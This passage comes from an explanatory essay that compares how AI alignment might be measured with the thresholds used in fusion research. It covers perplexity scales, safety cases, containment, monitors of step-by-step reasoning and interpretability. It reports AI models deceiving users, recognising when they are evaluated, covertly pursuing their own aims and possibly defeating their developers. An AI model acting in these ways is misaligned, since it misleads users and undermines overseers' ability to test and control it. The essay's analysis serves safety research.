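- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The claim about detectability matters most, because finding no subversion in tests or in use would be much weaker evidence if models could hide such reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. The arrangement resembles Artsimovich's invitation to Culham, although the British team measured a temperature and Apollo will have to make a judgement.

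### One scale for different systems

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common scale for the industry, but it measures capability rather than alignment. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word), so a lower value means better prediction.

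The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The middle column converts each level to a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
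| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels. Physicists knew that a D-T plasma could not ignite below 4.3 keV long before any machine reached that temperature, whereas OpenAI could link an ability to 0.91 only after it had trained GPT-4.

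The scale also needs common rules. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 170, the second model's log-perplexity is 24 per cent lower. Dividing the total log-loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion.

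Other weaknesses are harder to correct. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same. Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, so the scale does not show how much progress remains.

Even a perfect version would measure only how capable a model is. Developers have likewise been more specific about when a model becomes dangerous than about when it is safe enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, but requires only that those safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

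### What a bad result rules out

A model that often deceives its users is not aligned, however well it does on other measures. A high misbehaviour rate therefore shows that a model falls short, much as a low triple product shows that a plasma falls short of the Lawson criterion. OpenAI could act on GPT-6.1 Astra's results without knowing what a good enough model would look like.

Good results are less informative, partly because researchers can test only for failures they have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Fusion also had requirements beyond the triple product, but engineers could list most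 of them decades ahead, including a reactor wall and a supply of tritium.

### Safety cases as a threshold

Some researchers want to judge safety by a structured argument instead of a single number. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The main claim in a safety case rests on narrower claims, each of which needs supporting evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why a system is "safe enough", meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

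OpenAI adopted the idea for training on 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for "structured safety documentation" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

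The guidelines do allow for numerical thresholds. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognise tests, set specific thresholds that block further progress, keep tamper-proof records and be able to pause a run automatically. If a developer published its thresholds before a run, outsiders could see whether it relaxed them after a disappointing result. Helion's change of goal was visible for the same reason. But developers would still set the values by judgement, and the guidelines do not cover deployment.

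Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that even full implementation would be enough, though he thinks it would be far better than current practice.

A safety case can also succeed without showing that a model is aligned. In its plans for research on safety cases, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reasoned that capability tests were sufficient for existing models, which were too weak to cause an irreversible loss of human control. This was a real threshold for that risk, since a model that cannot cause such a loss is safe in that respect whatever it is inclined to do. The argument no longer applies once models are capable of causing one.

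Developers can then argue that they have contained the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases but "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During training, it depends heavily on isolated computing environments and monitoring. Outsiders can test containment by attacking it, so the parts of a safety case that do not depend on the model's intentions are the easiest to check. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

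An argument about intentions is harder to complete. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming* sketches how a developer might argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by covertly pursuing its own aims, but says the sketch "currently lacks crucial details" that a strong case would need. A developer that sets out to argue that a model is safe may also stop looking for evidence that it isn't.

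### Whether the distance can be measured at all

Yudkowsky's objection extends beyond perplexity. He has long argued that alignment methods must work the first time on a system powerful enough to defeat its developers, because they would get no second attempt. Tests on weaker systems cannot settle whether the methods will work on such a system. NIF's designers also extrapolated from weaker machines and were wrong, but a failed shot destroyed only a capsule, so they could keep trying until they found out why.

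One reply is to take smaller steps. OpenAI says its trouble with the long-running model reinforced the value of iterative deployment, in which developers release systems gradually and learn from each failure. Pachocki proposes a series of limits, each with conditions for going beyond it. The fusion cases give this approach some support, because predictions were much more accurate near conditions that experimenters had already tested.

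But a small step in a measured quantity can still change results greatly, as it did when NIF approached ignition. If dangerous abilities appear as suddenly as some of those on Pachocki's scale, a small change in perplexity may bring a large change in behaviour. Gradual deployment also works only while failures are small enough to recover from, a condition Yudkowsky expects to fail.

Measurements of alignment may also get worse. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated or trained. Fusion researchers' instruments, by contrast, improved as their plasmas approached ignition.

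Alignment also lacks an agreed definition of success. Developers and users can want different things from a model, and nobody has set a number for how reliably it must do them. Fusion researchers disagree about the meaning of gain and ignition too, but each of their definitions has a formula. Alignment researchers can avoid the problem by setting a limit for each known failure, as long as they remember that the list may be incomplete.

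Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the most direct answer to models that behave differently in tests, because researchers who could read a model's aims from its internals would rely less on how it behaves under observation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "brain scan" that would find deception, power-seeking and other problems. He reports that Anthropic identified over 30 million internal features, each corresponding to a concept, in a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case researchers had found at most about 3 per cent. That fraction could measure progress, but Amodei accepts that even with a complete list, researchers would still have to work out how to use it to reduce risk.

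### Dates for solving alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. The team lasted ten months, until May 2024. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted that it could not fully rely on alignment for systems much weaker than superintelligence. The company could still make a breakthrough before the four years end in July 2027, but nothing it has published suggests that it is close.

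In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious in his own forecast, where he strongly bet that a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI would arrive within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

The 2027 deadline has not passed, and the evidence so far is mixed. In an exercise Amodei describes, several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. In the larger AuditBench tests of 2026, tools for examining a model's internals helped less than a tool that wrote more varied prompts.

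Both companies may also find it hard to tell whether they have succeeded. OpenAI did not define "solve" in measurable terms, and Anthropic's goal does not specify what counts as "reliably" or "most". ITER's researchers, by contrast, can check whether they have reached a gain of 10 by dividing the fusion power by the power used to heat the plasma.

### Why lateness matters more in alignment

A delay in building a fusion plant postpones its benefits and can do harm, since other power stations go on burning fuel in the meantime, but ITER's delays have not made its plasma any harder to confine. AI systems, however, become more capable while alignment researchers study them, so an alignment method that arrives five years late may have to work on systems very different from those it was designed for.

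Amodei calls this "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". In the same essay he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both his forecasts were right, such systems would arrive three to nine years before there was a reliable way to examine them. Pachocki similarly thinks AI could help produce many rapid advances in training as soon as 2027, and that progress in alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

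The gap between the two dates therefore matters more than either date, and developers can narrow it by moving either one. Amodei recommended export controls on chips partly so that democracies could "spend" some of their lead on interpretability. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If every developer kept to such limits, late alignment would delay a benefit, as late fusion does.

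That plan depends on the threshold that alignment lacks. Reuters found that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). His one example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such a monitor could still miss too much, so before developers build the model it will watch, they would have to agree on how much it must catch.
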